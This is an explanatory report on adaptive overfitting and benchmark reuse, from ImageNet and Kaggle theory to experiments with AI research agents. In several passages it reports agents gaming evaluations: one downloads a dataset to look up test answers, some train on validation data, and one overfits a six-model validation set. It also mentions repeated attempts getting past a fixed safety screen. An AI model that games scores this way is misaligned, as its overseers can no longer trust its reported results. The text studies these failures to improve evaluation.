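A fixed test can become useless even if no one has shown that model selection overfitted to it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes the project's tests. Language model developers had reported scores on it since August 2024. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, announced that it had stopped reporting the scores.

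Faulty tests were one reason. In 35.5% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. Including problems with other faults, about 82 were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no honest solution could pass the tests for those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

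The other reason was exposure in training, since the problems and their solutions come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included the release notes that had introduced it.

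Strict tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while remembered fixes raise scores by helping models pass tests they could not have passed from the description alone. A model that has seen more of the fixes can therefore score higher than a model that is better at programming.

Passing the tests also does not mean that a project would accept the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed passing solutions to four maintainers of three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems, and they would have rejected many of them. This gap between passing and being accepted is a fault in what the benchmark measures, and it would exist even if each developer had submitted only one model.

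Developers may well have overfitted SWE-bench Verified by selection too, since they could choose between versions of a model by their scores on it, but none of this evidence can show that they did. A clean experiment would need new problems from the same projects, with sound tests, and models trained on neither the old solutions nor the new ones.

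## Why heavy reuse has often done little harm

If researchers submit 10,000 models to ImageNet's 50,000-image test set and learn only whether each one passes, the worst-case bound on the error in their scores is 26 percentage points. Yet in the replications, overfitting could account for at most a few points, and in most Kaggle competitions the public and private scores nearly matched. Researchers have proposed several explanations: candidates may resemble each other, having many classes may make the test labels hard to guess, developers may use little of the feedback they get, and successful models may have short descriptions. An automated pipeline could weaken each of these protections.

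### Candidates that make similar mistakes

Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, but would have agreed on 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

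The union bound does not account for this overlap. If two candidates are similar and one has an accurate score, the other's score can be far off only because of the examples on which they differ, so the second candidate adds less to the total risk.

If researchers fix their models in advance and each is 75.6% accurate, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 scores will all be within one point of the truth. Allowing for 85% agreement between the models raises the number to about a million. It rises to 100 million under the further assumption that all the models get the same easy images right and make mistakes independently on the rest. Real ImageNet models don't quite fit this assumption, because their mistakes overlap on the harder images too. Mania and colleagues expect the overlap to make the true number even larger, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* criticises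 the assumption as difficult to verify.

The required size of the test set grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, so a fourfold increase from 2,500 to 10,000 raises the requirement only from about 57,600 examples to 64,500.

The researchers also measured agreement in automated searches on CIFAR-10. In one, they compared 20 randomly chosen designs from DARTS, a method that searches for network designs. The designs had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images. Most of that agreement comes from high accuracy, since models with independent errors would agree on about 94%. On both benchmarks, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. With that correlation, the best of 1,000 equally good candidates at the running gate would score about 1.8 points too high, compared with 2.9 if errors were independent.

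That calculation covers chance selection from a fixed list. With feedback, 26 pass/fail answers can produce a tree of 67 million possible candidates. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity still helps if a much smaller set of models can represent the tree. For 100 submissions to ImageNet with full scores, their theorem can lower the bound from about 30 points to 9.5 if every candidate agrees with one of these representative models on 98.5% of images. But a comparable improvement with 1,000 submissions requires 99.98% agreement. The researchers measured agreement only among models they had trained, which leaves out most of the tree.

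High agreement between models also doesn't stop a search from overfitting. The classifier described earlier can only guess on 400 of the gate's 2,000 examples. Two versions that differ only in those guesses agree on 90% of all the examples, more than the average pair of ImageNet models, yet a vote over about 80 such versions raises the holdout score by two points without any real improvement. Agents that keep editing the same training code will probably produce similar candidates, which reduces how much luck inflates the best score. That similarity offers much less protection if the agents keep and combine whichever small variations score well.

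### Many possible labels

With two classes, random guesses that score below 50% are as useful as ones that score above it, because the analyst can reverse every guess. With 1,000 classes, a wrong guess still leaves 999 possible labels.

Feldman and colleagues worked out how much this helps against an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the labels. With m classes, the largest possible inflation after k submissions is, ignoring constants and logarithms, of order

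max{ √(k/(mn)), k/n }.

While the first term is larger, reaching a given inflation takes m times as many submissions as it would at the two-class rate, √(k/n). The second term becomes larger once k exceeds n/m, which for ImageNet is only 50 submissions. From then on, an analyst can gain roughly one correct answer per submission. After 5,000 submissions the formula gives 10 points, compared with 32 at the two-class rate, so having 1,000 classes reduces the worst case by a factor of about three.

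It was unclear at first whether a practical attack could reach this limit. The efficient attack in the earlier 2019 paper needed a number of submissions that grew with m². Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found a faster one that matches the limit up to logarithmic factors, so the protection from extra classes grows in proportion to m, not m². If the analyst has only one submission, they predict class 1 for every example. If this scores at least 1/m, they keep class 1 as the final answer, and otherwise they switch to class 2. With more submissions, they divide the examples into groups and do much the same for each. The method works because chance makes some classes a little more common than others in any finite sample.

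Feldman and colleagues tried three attacks, each starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy. The strongest gained three points on ImageNet.

| What the attack varied | Gain in accuracy after 5,200 submissions |
|---|---|
| All images, guided by the model's class probabilities | 0.42 points |
| Only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident | 1.44 points |
| The same 10,000 images, choosing between the model's top two classes | 3.0 points |

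The correct label was among the model's top two classes for 85.3% of all images. For someone with a good model, ImageNet is therefore closer to a two-class problem on a few thousand hard images than to a 1,000-class problem on 50,000 images. Having many classes gives the test set less protection against people who know more about it.

Many automated gates don't have the protection of a large number of classes. The gate in the running example could easily be a two-class problem, and so could a safety screen or a medical test. A large number of classes also can't fully explain the reassuring results, because 40 of the 120 Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied used AUC, a measure for two-class problems.

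### Developers who use little of the feedback

Developers who see every score may still act as if they were using the Ladder, building on clear improvements and ignoring everything else. If they do, their candidates depend on no more information than the Ladder would have released, so Blum and Hardt's counting argument also applies to those candidates.

Suppose the best ImageNet score can rise from 56% to at most 83% over 10,000 submissions, and researchers react only when it gains a full point. There can be at most 27 such gains, so about 274 bits are enough to identify any candidate in the tree of possible submissions. The bound on the error falls from 26 points to 4.4 without any change to the benchmark or added noise.

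This could explain much of the gap between theory and experience, but it assumes that people ignore the other scores even when they can see them. The Ladder's proof does not support that assumption, because its guarantee depends on the algorithm withholding those scores. An automated agent has less reason to ignore them. The agents at Meta kept even tiny improvements, and those in the dashcam campaign read a leaderboard before proposing new experiments.

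In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) propose a different limit. They model an analyst as a state, which is everything the analyst currently remembers and believes. Each answer updates the state, and the next question depends only on the state. They then consider two biases that psychologists have found in people.

An analyst with a *recency bias* gives more weight to recent results. In the model, each update shrinks the effect of earlier answers by a factor λ. If λ is 0.9 and the analyst tracks a single number to three decimal places, an answer stops mattering after about 88 further steps. Even after thousands of submissions, each new one depends on only about the last 88 answers, and the error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

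An analyst with an *anchoring bias* relies on early results and reacts less and less to new ones. Eventually a new answer changes the analyst's state too little to affect the next question, and the search is no longer adaptive. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, behaves this way when its steps shrink over time. The guarantee for these analysts also requires noise in the answers.

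Even so, a forgetful analyst can badly overfit a small holdout set. For 10,000 submissions with full scores and a memory of 88 answers, the bound on overfitting is about 10 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images and 41 points on the running gate's 2,000 examples.

How the analyst forgets also matters. Zrnic and Hardt show that an analyst who sees only the last few submissions and scores can overfit as much as one who sees them all, because a submission can carry information about earlier results. Similarly, an AI agent may start each session with no memory of past scores, but if it inherits the current training code, it also inherits every change it kept because of earlier scores. The guarantee for analysts with recency bias also no longer holds if the analyst's state has unlimited precision, because the state can then store old answers in ever smaller decimal places.

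The paper has no data on real analysts. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* objects that the hypothesis seems untestable and does not help prevent or detect overfitting. Automation makes the hypothesis easier to test, at least for agents. A team could run the same agent twice, change a few early scores in one run, and see how long the later candidates continue to differ between the runs.

### Models with short descriptions

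The remaining explanation is that a short description of the final model limits overfitting, however developers searched for it. The same reasoning applied to the search over 12 training options. Counting a neural network's parameters gives a useless limit because there are millions of them. Arora and Zhang, in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, instead count the bits an expert would need to reproduce the result.

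The imaginary expert has been asleep since the test set was created, and so knows all the science published before then and none published since. The expert would understand "Train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is an old technique. Researchers invented batch normalization after the ImageNet test set was created and may have adopted it partly because it raised test scores, so the description has to define it, which takes about 100 bits.

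The expert had no contact with the test set, so the list of models they could build from descriptions of a given length was fixed before anyone drew the test examples. The union bound therefore applies to the whole list, however many models researchers tried before finding the one they published. The description can leave out the trained parameters if most random starting values lead to a similar result. A team that picks a lucky starting value must include it in the description, but one chosen from 10,000 adds only about 13 bits.

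Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known ImageNet models. They used top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Error on the test images | Length of description | Upper bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.4% to 9.5% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.1% to 10.4% |

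The ranges depend on whether English is counted at one bit per character or ten bits per word, and on whether the expert already knows the methods of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's creators developed it on data from 2010 and submitted their paper before that contest began, so its methods may not have been influenced by the 2012 test set.

So overfitting accounts for at most about three to five points of these models' scores, with 95% confidence. This limit is far lower than the worst case for thousands of submissions, but it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the unexplained gap in the ImageNet replication. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement. They chose the expert's vocabulary nine years after the test set, and they left a full version of the simplified English used for the ten-bit estimate to future work.

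The same description guarantees much less at a small gate. If a model scores 82% on 2,000 examples, a 426-bit description guarantees only that the model's true accuracy is above 54%. Harmful overfitting can also be described in very few bits. Describing the vote that gained two points from 80 lists of guesses takes only the random seed and a record of which lists the analyst kept, or roughly 80 bits.

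An automated search could have a long or a short description. If each of the 325 changes that the agents at Meta accepted took 30 bits to describe, the final model would need almost 10,000 bits, and the bound would be 16 points if the metric were accuracy. But if the team had fixed the agent before drawing the evaluation data, the expert could rerun it with only the random seeds and the 1,097 accept or reject decisions, which would bring the bound back to 5.4 points. This shorter description isn't valid if the agent's own training data included information about the test set. Researchers have begun to test how far the results of AI agents can be compressed.

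### How well the explanations fit together

These explanations rest on different kinds of evidence. Mania and colleagues measured similarity in real models but calculated its benefit, and they don't know whether models for other tasks are as similar as image classifiers. Feldman and colleagues tested the number of classes directly, by varying it in simulations with 100,000 random labels and counting how many submissions their attack needed to inflate the score by a fixed amount. The count grew slightly faster than the number of classes. This shows that extra classes slow down a deliberate attack, but not that they protected ImageNet from ordinary researchers. The description-length explanation rests on a calculation for two successful models. The data are consistent with the idea that developers ignore most feedback, but don't confirm it.

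These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to involve several of them. Some can be combined formally. The bound for many classes also holds when the number of bits an analyst learns is limited, so we can apply it to the researchers who react only to full-point gains. With 1,000 equally likely labels, the bound for these researchers falls from 4.4 points to about 0.8. Real researchers can rule out most labels in advance, so they would get only part of that reduction.

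Other savings overlap. Models built from the same few components tend to make similar mistakes and also have short descriptions, so a team can't count both savings in full. Likewise, a record of the feedback and a description of the final model are two ways of counting the same candidates, so a team can use the smaller count but can't multiply the savings.

The benchmark studies cannot show how much each factor contributed, because researchers observed years of reuse without controlling any of the factors. A team with an automated pipeline could make a cleaner comparison. It could give an agent every score in one set of runs and only the scores that are clear improvements in another, then test the chosen models on fresh examples.

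## Experiments with automated model search and AI research agents

Researchers who run a search themselves can record every score it receives and test the candidates it selects on examples it never used. They also see the candidates that failed, which are mostly missing from benchmark studies. The simplest experiments of this kind use programs that tune a model's settings, while more recent ones use AI agents that write the training code.

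### When tuning makes a model worse

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast a network learns or how deep a decision tree can grow. A tuning program trains a model with each of many configurations, measures each model's error on validation data and keeps the best configuration so far, the *incumbent*. Each new incumbent has a lower validation error than the last, but its true error can be higher. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define *overtuning* as the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point.

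Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%, a later incumbent lowers it to 16%, and the search ends with one at 17%. The overtuning is one point. Dividing that by the four points the search had gained gives a *relative overtuning* of 0.25. If the search had ended at 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25. A value above 1 means the tuned model is worse than the first configuration, which is often the default.

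Overtuning occurs only when errors in the validation scores change which configuration ranks first, so a validation set that inflates every configuration's score equally does not cause it.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches from seven published studies that had recorded both validation and test scores. These searches drew configurations at random or from a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not affect which configurations were tried next. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and 10% ended with a model worse than the first configuration. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of searches ended with a model worse than the first configuration.

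The 10% figure excludes the 38.5% of searches in which test performance never improved by as much as 0.1 percentage points, because dividing by such a small gain would give meaningless ratios. The 10% corresponds to about 6% of all searches. The actual share could be higher, because a search that never improves on its first configuration can still end with a worse one.

### Inflated scores and poor choices

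One of the seven studies contains 14,400 random searches, each with 500 configurations, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples. The simplest setup used a fifth of the examples for validation. The table shows averages derived from the regressions Schneider and colleagues fitted, for CatBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) with accuracy as the score.

| After 500 configurations | 100 validation examples | 1,000 validation examples |
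|---|---|---|
| Winner's validation score minus its test score | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Winner's shortfall from the best of the 500 on test data | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Chance of some overtuning | 72% | 58% |

With 100 validation examples, the winner's validation score was 5.1 points too high, but the winner was only 1.8 points worse than the best configuration available. Even the 1.8 points is a slight overestimate, because the configuration with the best test score owes part of its lead to luck. A team that just wants a good configuration therefore loses less than two points. But if a gate compares the winner's validation score with a fixed threshold, the winner can pass even when its true performance is about five points below that threshold.

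If every configuration had been 80% accurate, with independent errors, luck would have raised the best of 500 scores by about 12 points with 100 examples and 3.8 points with 1,000. The inflation is smaller for real configurations because they share many mistakes and differ in quality. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the scores from 25 splits of the same data, cut the 5.1 points to about 2.3. It needs no new labels but takes 25 training runs per configuration.

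Longer searches had more overtuning, though the effect levelled off. In the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning peak after about 380 configurations. The curve is a parabola, which always turns down eventually, so we cannot use it to predict what would happen after 5,000 configurations.

Some searches in the same study used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. In searches of 250 configurations, two such programs had 9% and 21% higher odds of some overtuning than random search. When overtuning occurred, however, it was about a quarter smaller, and one of the programs found better configurations than random search did. Schneider and colleagues also cite a comparison by Schröder and colleagues (2025) on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimisation produced more inflated scores than random search but slightly better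 results on outer test data.

### Agents that scored their own work

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research agent from Meta that works on past Kaggle competitions. It keeps a population of solutions, which eight language-model agents improve or combine in parallel.

Earlier agents often measured their own validation scores, on data splits that could change from one solution to the next. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a finding by Toledo and colleagues (2025) that the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted the solution with the best test score instead of the best validation score.

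Overfitting does not explain all of that difference. Picking the best of many solutions by test score also selects for luck on the test set, so it would raise the medal rate even if the validation scores were unbiased.

AIRA2 scores solutions in a separate environment instead of letting the agents score their own work. Before the search, the researchers split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search, and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents see a solution's score on the search examples but never those examples' labels. The table shows the average percentile rank in 30 competitions, where 100 would mean first place on the human leaderboard.

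| Running time | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Agents score themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In the paper's text, the gains from the change in evaluation are slightly smaller but still large, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72 hours.

### Was it noise or overfitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had limited earlier agents more than memorization of the data had. Their evidence is that test performance kept rising even when they selected solutions by scores on the search examples, which the agents had been optimizing throughout. They also found that choosing the final submission on those examples rather than on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference.

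The timing of the gains also fits their explanation. Overfitting that builds up during a long search should start small and grow, but the advantage of hidden evaluation was already 16.5 points after three hours. Whether the advantage grew afterwards is unclear, since each difference in the table has a standard error of about five points if we treat the runs as independent.

Scoring similar solutions on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, as in the Ladder's paired comparison, even without memorisation. Agents that change the evaluation split from one solution to the next lose this precision, and a solution scored on an easy split can remain top-ranked for the rest of the search.

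Bugs in scoring code can also produce falsely good scores. In one competition, an agent's scoring code compared text labels with numbers, and the library returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that selected on this score would have kept the solution as its best, because no later candidate could beat it.

But the experiment does not isolate noise as the cause, because the new protocol simultaneously fixed the split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and added a separate selection set. Hiding the labels alone could have prevented some memorization. Noise and overfitting also overlap, since a solution that wins because of an easy split is an example of selection bias.

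The two observations are weaker evidence about a threshold gate than about the quality of the submissions. The search score can rise faster than test performance, and a gate would then promote models whose test performance is below its threshold. The untouched examples also can't reveal solutions that the agents would have found if luck had not led the search elsewhere. A more direct check would compare the final solution's score on the search examples with its score on the test set, in the competition's units.

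The searches were also fairly short. On demanding tasks, an agent with one GPU evaluates 1 to 20 solutions a day, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, so eight GPUs would allow at most about 480 in 72 hours. They expect true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

A separate selection set uses up labelled data. In a study of hyperparameter search that Schneider and colleagues cite, holding out an extra set for the final choice made results worse. AIRA2 did well despite giving up 20% of its training data, but its gains came from the whole protocol, and the selection set seems to have contributed little to them.

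Hiding labels also works only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. On a second benchmark, AIRA2 beat the best published results on 11 of 20 tasks, but a manual audit found problems with five of the 11. For a set of finance questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet and looked up the answers, which gave it a perfect score, compared with the best published score of 0.78.

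### Validation and test gaps on 18 research tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents under identical conditions. Each agent tried to improve a published method on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs of 100 steps per task (324 runs across all agents). The agents saw only validation results. At the end of each run, the framework took the version with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data.

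An earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), reported the best of three runs by test score, which introduces selection bias into the result. The 2026 version averages the three runs instead.

Zou and colleagues express each improvement as a fraction of the metric's full range, so on an accuracy task 0.01 is one percentage point. The average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent. The average test improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.193.

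These gaps are absolute values, so a test result counts the same whether it is better or worse than the validation result, and sampling error alone would produce a positive average. Some tasks also test accuracy on unfamiliar data, where distribution shift may add to the gap. The figures therefore put a rough limit on how much the validation scores misled each agent, but they cannot show that the scores were too high.

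The gaps matter most on tasks where progress was difficult. Autoresearch keeps every change that raises the validation score and discards the rest. On the nine tasks with the fewest opportunities for improvement, its average test gain was 0.035 and its average gap was 0.023, the largest gap among the six agents. If most of that gap came from inflated validation scores, much of the apparent progress was luck.

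Across all six agents, runs with larger gaps on these nine tasks tended to have smaller test gains. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but part of the link is automatic because a low test score both reduces the gain and widens the gap. Zou and colleagues define a signed version of the gap, and averaging it would help separate overfitting from noise.

### Reproducing a strategy from 32 tokens

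For human research, the description-length argument depends on someone's judgement of what an expert without access to the test set would already know. AI agents make the idea easier to test, because a fresh agent knows nothing about an earlier search except what its prompt contains. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran this test on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. The experiment had three roles, all played by Claude Opus:

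1. An *explorer* edits the training code, trains models and receives each model's validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, a *compressor* reads its logs and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A *reproducer* receives this message and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It implements the strategy without any further tuning.

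One of the longer messages, for CIFAR-10, lists the network's layer sizes, learning rate and batch size, and specifies training without data augmentation.

With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 new bests. The count was the same with 64 tokens. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the other was on CIFAR-10. In another test, a language-model strategy with about 30 non-standard choices survived compression to 16 tokens, but not to eight.

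The 5% margin is wide for a gate. If the explorer reports 82% accuracy, a reproducer with 78.1% still counts as a success, so the test would miss a score inflated by two points. On some datasets the message hardly mattered. Reproducers with an empty message reached 91.1% on a sentiment task and 79.2% on the census data, both within 5% of the best models in a companion experiment (94.3% and 81.9%). The result is more informative for synthetic gene data, where an empty message gave 61.8% and the best model reached 74.9%.

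A short message also gives a weak formal guarantee. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the union bound over all possible 32-token messages allows an error of 20 points with 5,000 validation examples and six points with 50,000. Bertran and colleagues consider this bound loose because few of the possible messages describe a sensible strategy. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

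The most direct evidence comes from a simpler check, in which Bertran and colleagues scored each new best candidate on a holdout set that no agent saw and that was as large as the validation set. The validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, although the explorers received full validation scores throughout. Every task had at least 5,000 validation examples, and at that size a few hundred rounds of feedback caused little overfitting.

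### One bit of feedback per model

In another experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback per model, indicating whether it had beaten the best one so far. This is stricter than the original Ladder, which also releases a rounded score. Bertran and colleagues ran the explorer on each dataset three times with full scores and three times with one-bit feedback. On all eight datasets, the explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on holdout data as those with full scores, or slightly better.

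A team could therefore hide the scores from its agents with little loss, at least on tasks like these. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer. But the explorers with full scores did not overfit noticeably either, so the experiment can't show that restricting feedback prevents overfitting. It also doesn't show that agents ignore the details of scores they can see.

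Restricted feedback allows a much better guarantee. Before the search, Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 50 models and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can occur at any of the remaining 49 submissions. That gives C(49,6), or about 14 million, possible histories up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 examples, the union bound implies with 95% confidence that every improvement's score is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. A tighter version uses the fact that accuracies far from 50% vary less. The table shows its margins for the final model on each of the five classification tasks.

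| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which was within the guaranteed margins on all five tasks. In some cases the margins for early and late models did not overlap, which shows that the agent made real progress.

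For the running gate with 2,000 examples, the simpler version of the bound gives 7.4 points for the same limits. Allowing 1,000 models but still only seven improvements would raise it to just 10 points. The limit on improvements does the most to keep the bound small, as the limit on passes does for SparseValidate.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no other information about the validation examples. Most of these datasets have been public for years, so Claude may have seen some of the examples during training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained image models on ImageNet for this reason. They add that the explorers improved gradually, which would be odd if they already had the answers, but acknowledge that only newly collected data would settle the question.

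### Agents that trained on the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In five of the eight tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and in two of those five they added wrong labels.

The agents soon discovered that they could train on the validation examples. At 38 of the 102 new bests, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The reproducers, this time with messages of up to 128 tokens, failed to come within 5% of the explorer at each of those 38 and at six of the other 64.

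The design made a perfect detection rate likely. A reproducer that has never seen the validation examples should score about the same on them as on the holdout set. If the explorer's validation result is 10% better than its own holdout result, the reproducer will almost certainly fall more than 5% short of that validation result, unless it happens to build a better model.

The experiment also tested leakage more than adaptive overfitting, since the agents copied the examples into their training data instead of gradually fitting to them through scores. It shows that a fresh agent can expose a large leak. Detecting scores inflated by one or two points would require a much smaller margin or, more simply, fresh examples.

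### A search scored on six models

A search can also overfit within a few dozen attempts. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing a model on every task is expensive, so they looked for ways to estimate its score on a set of 107 tasks from 32 of them. In one experiment, they asked a coding agent to invent better methods for choosing the 32 tasks and estimating the full score from the results.

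The researchers had results from six models for this search. They scored each method by fitting it on five models and predicting the sixth model's score, leaving out each model in turn. The coding agent received the average error and revised its method. The researchers kept a seventh model's results hidden and used them only for a separate test of each method.

Across 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

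The main weakness was that validation used only six models. Each score drew on results from 107 tasks, but the aim was to predict scores for new models, so the sample size was six. For each model, a method had to predict two figures, the average score with partial credit and the share of tasks fully completed, so the validation error depended on only 12 numbers. The agent could choose from about 10^27 possible sets of 32 tasks and could also change the prediction formula. With that much freedom, it could find a method that predicted those 12 numbers almost exactly but was no better at predicting new models.

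Leaving out one model at a time did not prevent this. It stops a method from fitting its parameters to the model it predicts, but the agent still chose between methods by their errors on all six. Picking the best of 34 unrelated methods could hardly have reduced the error to 0.01 points, because all 12 predictions would have had to be nearly perfect at once. The search must have fitted the six models, either through the feedback or directly from their results, which the agent also had.

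The final test is also too small to show whether the later methods are slightly better or slightly worse in general, since it used only one held-out model. That model, the seventh, was also harder to predict from the start. Still, a 2.4-point improvement on the six validation models brought no improvement on the seventh.

This result is compatible with those of Bertran and colleagues. Several hundred rounds did little harm to validation sets with thousands of examples, while 34 rounds exhausted a set of six. To judge a gate, a team therefore has to count the units that vary independently in the population it cares about. A medical test set with 2,000 scans from seven hospitals may have only seven such units if the question is how well a model works at a new hospital.

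### From hundreds of candidates to thousands

Most of these searches scored between 34 and several hundred candidates. Some pipelines, such as the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, have scored many more, but without the same checks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that repeated attempts can eventually get past a fixed safety screen.

A team with a hidden second holdout set could check a much longer search the way Bertran and colleagues did, by scoring a candidate on the second set only when it sets a new best on the first. If 10,000 equally good candidates were tested in random order, only about ten would set a new best. A search that makes real progress would produce more, but still far fewer than 10,000. Comparing the scores on the two sets would then show when the first holdout score stopped tracking the true score, which can't be predicted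 from any of the shorter experiments.
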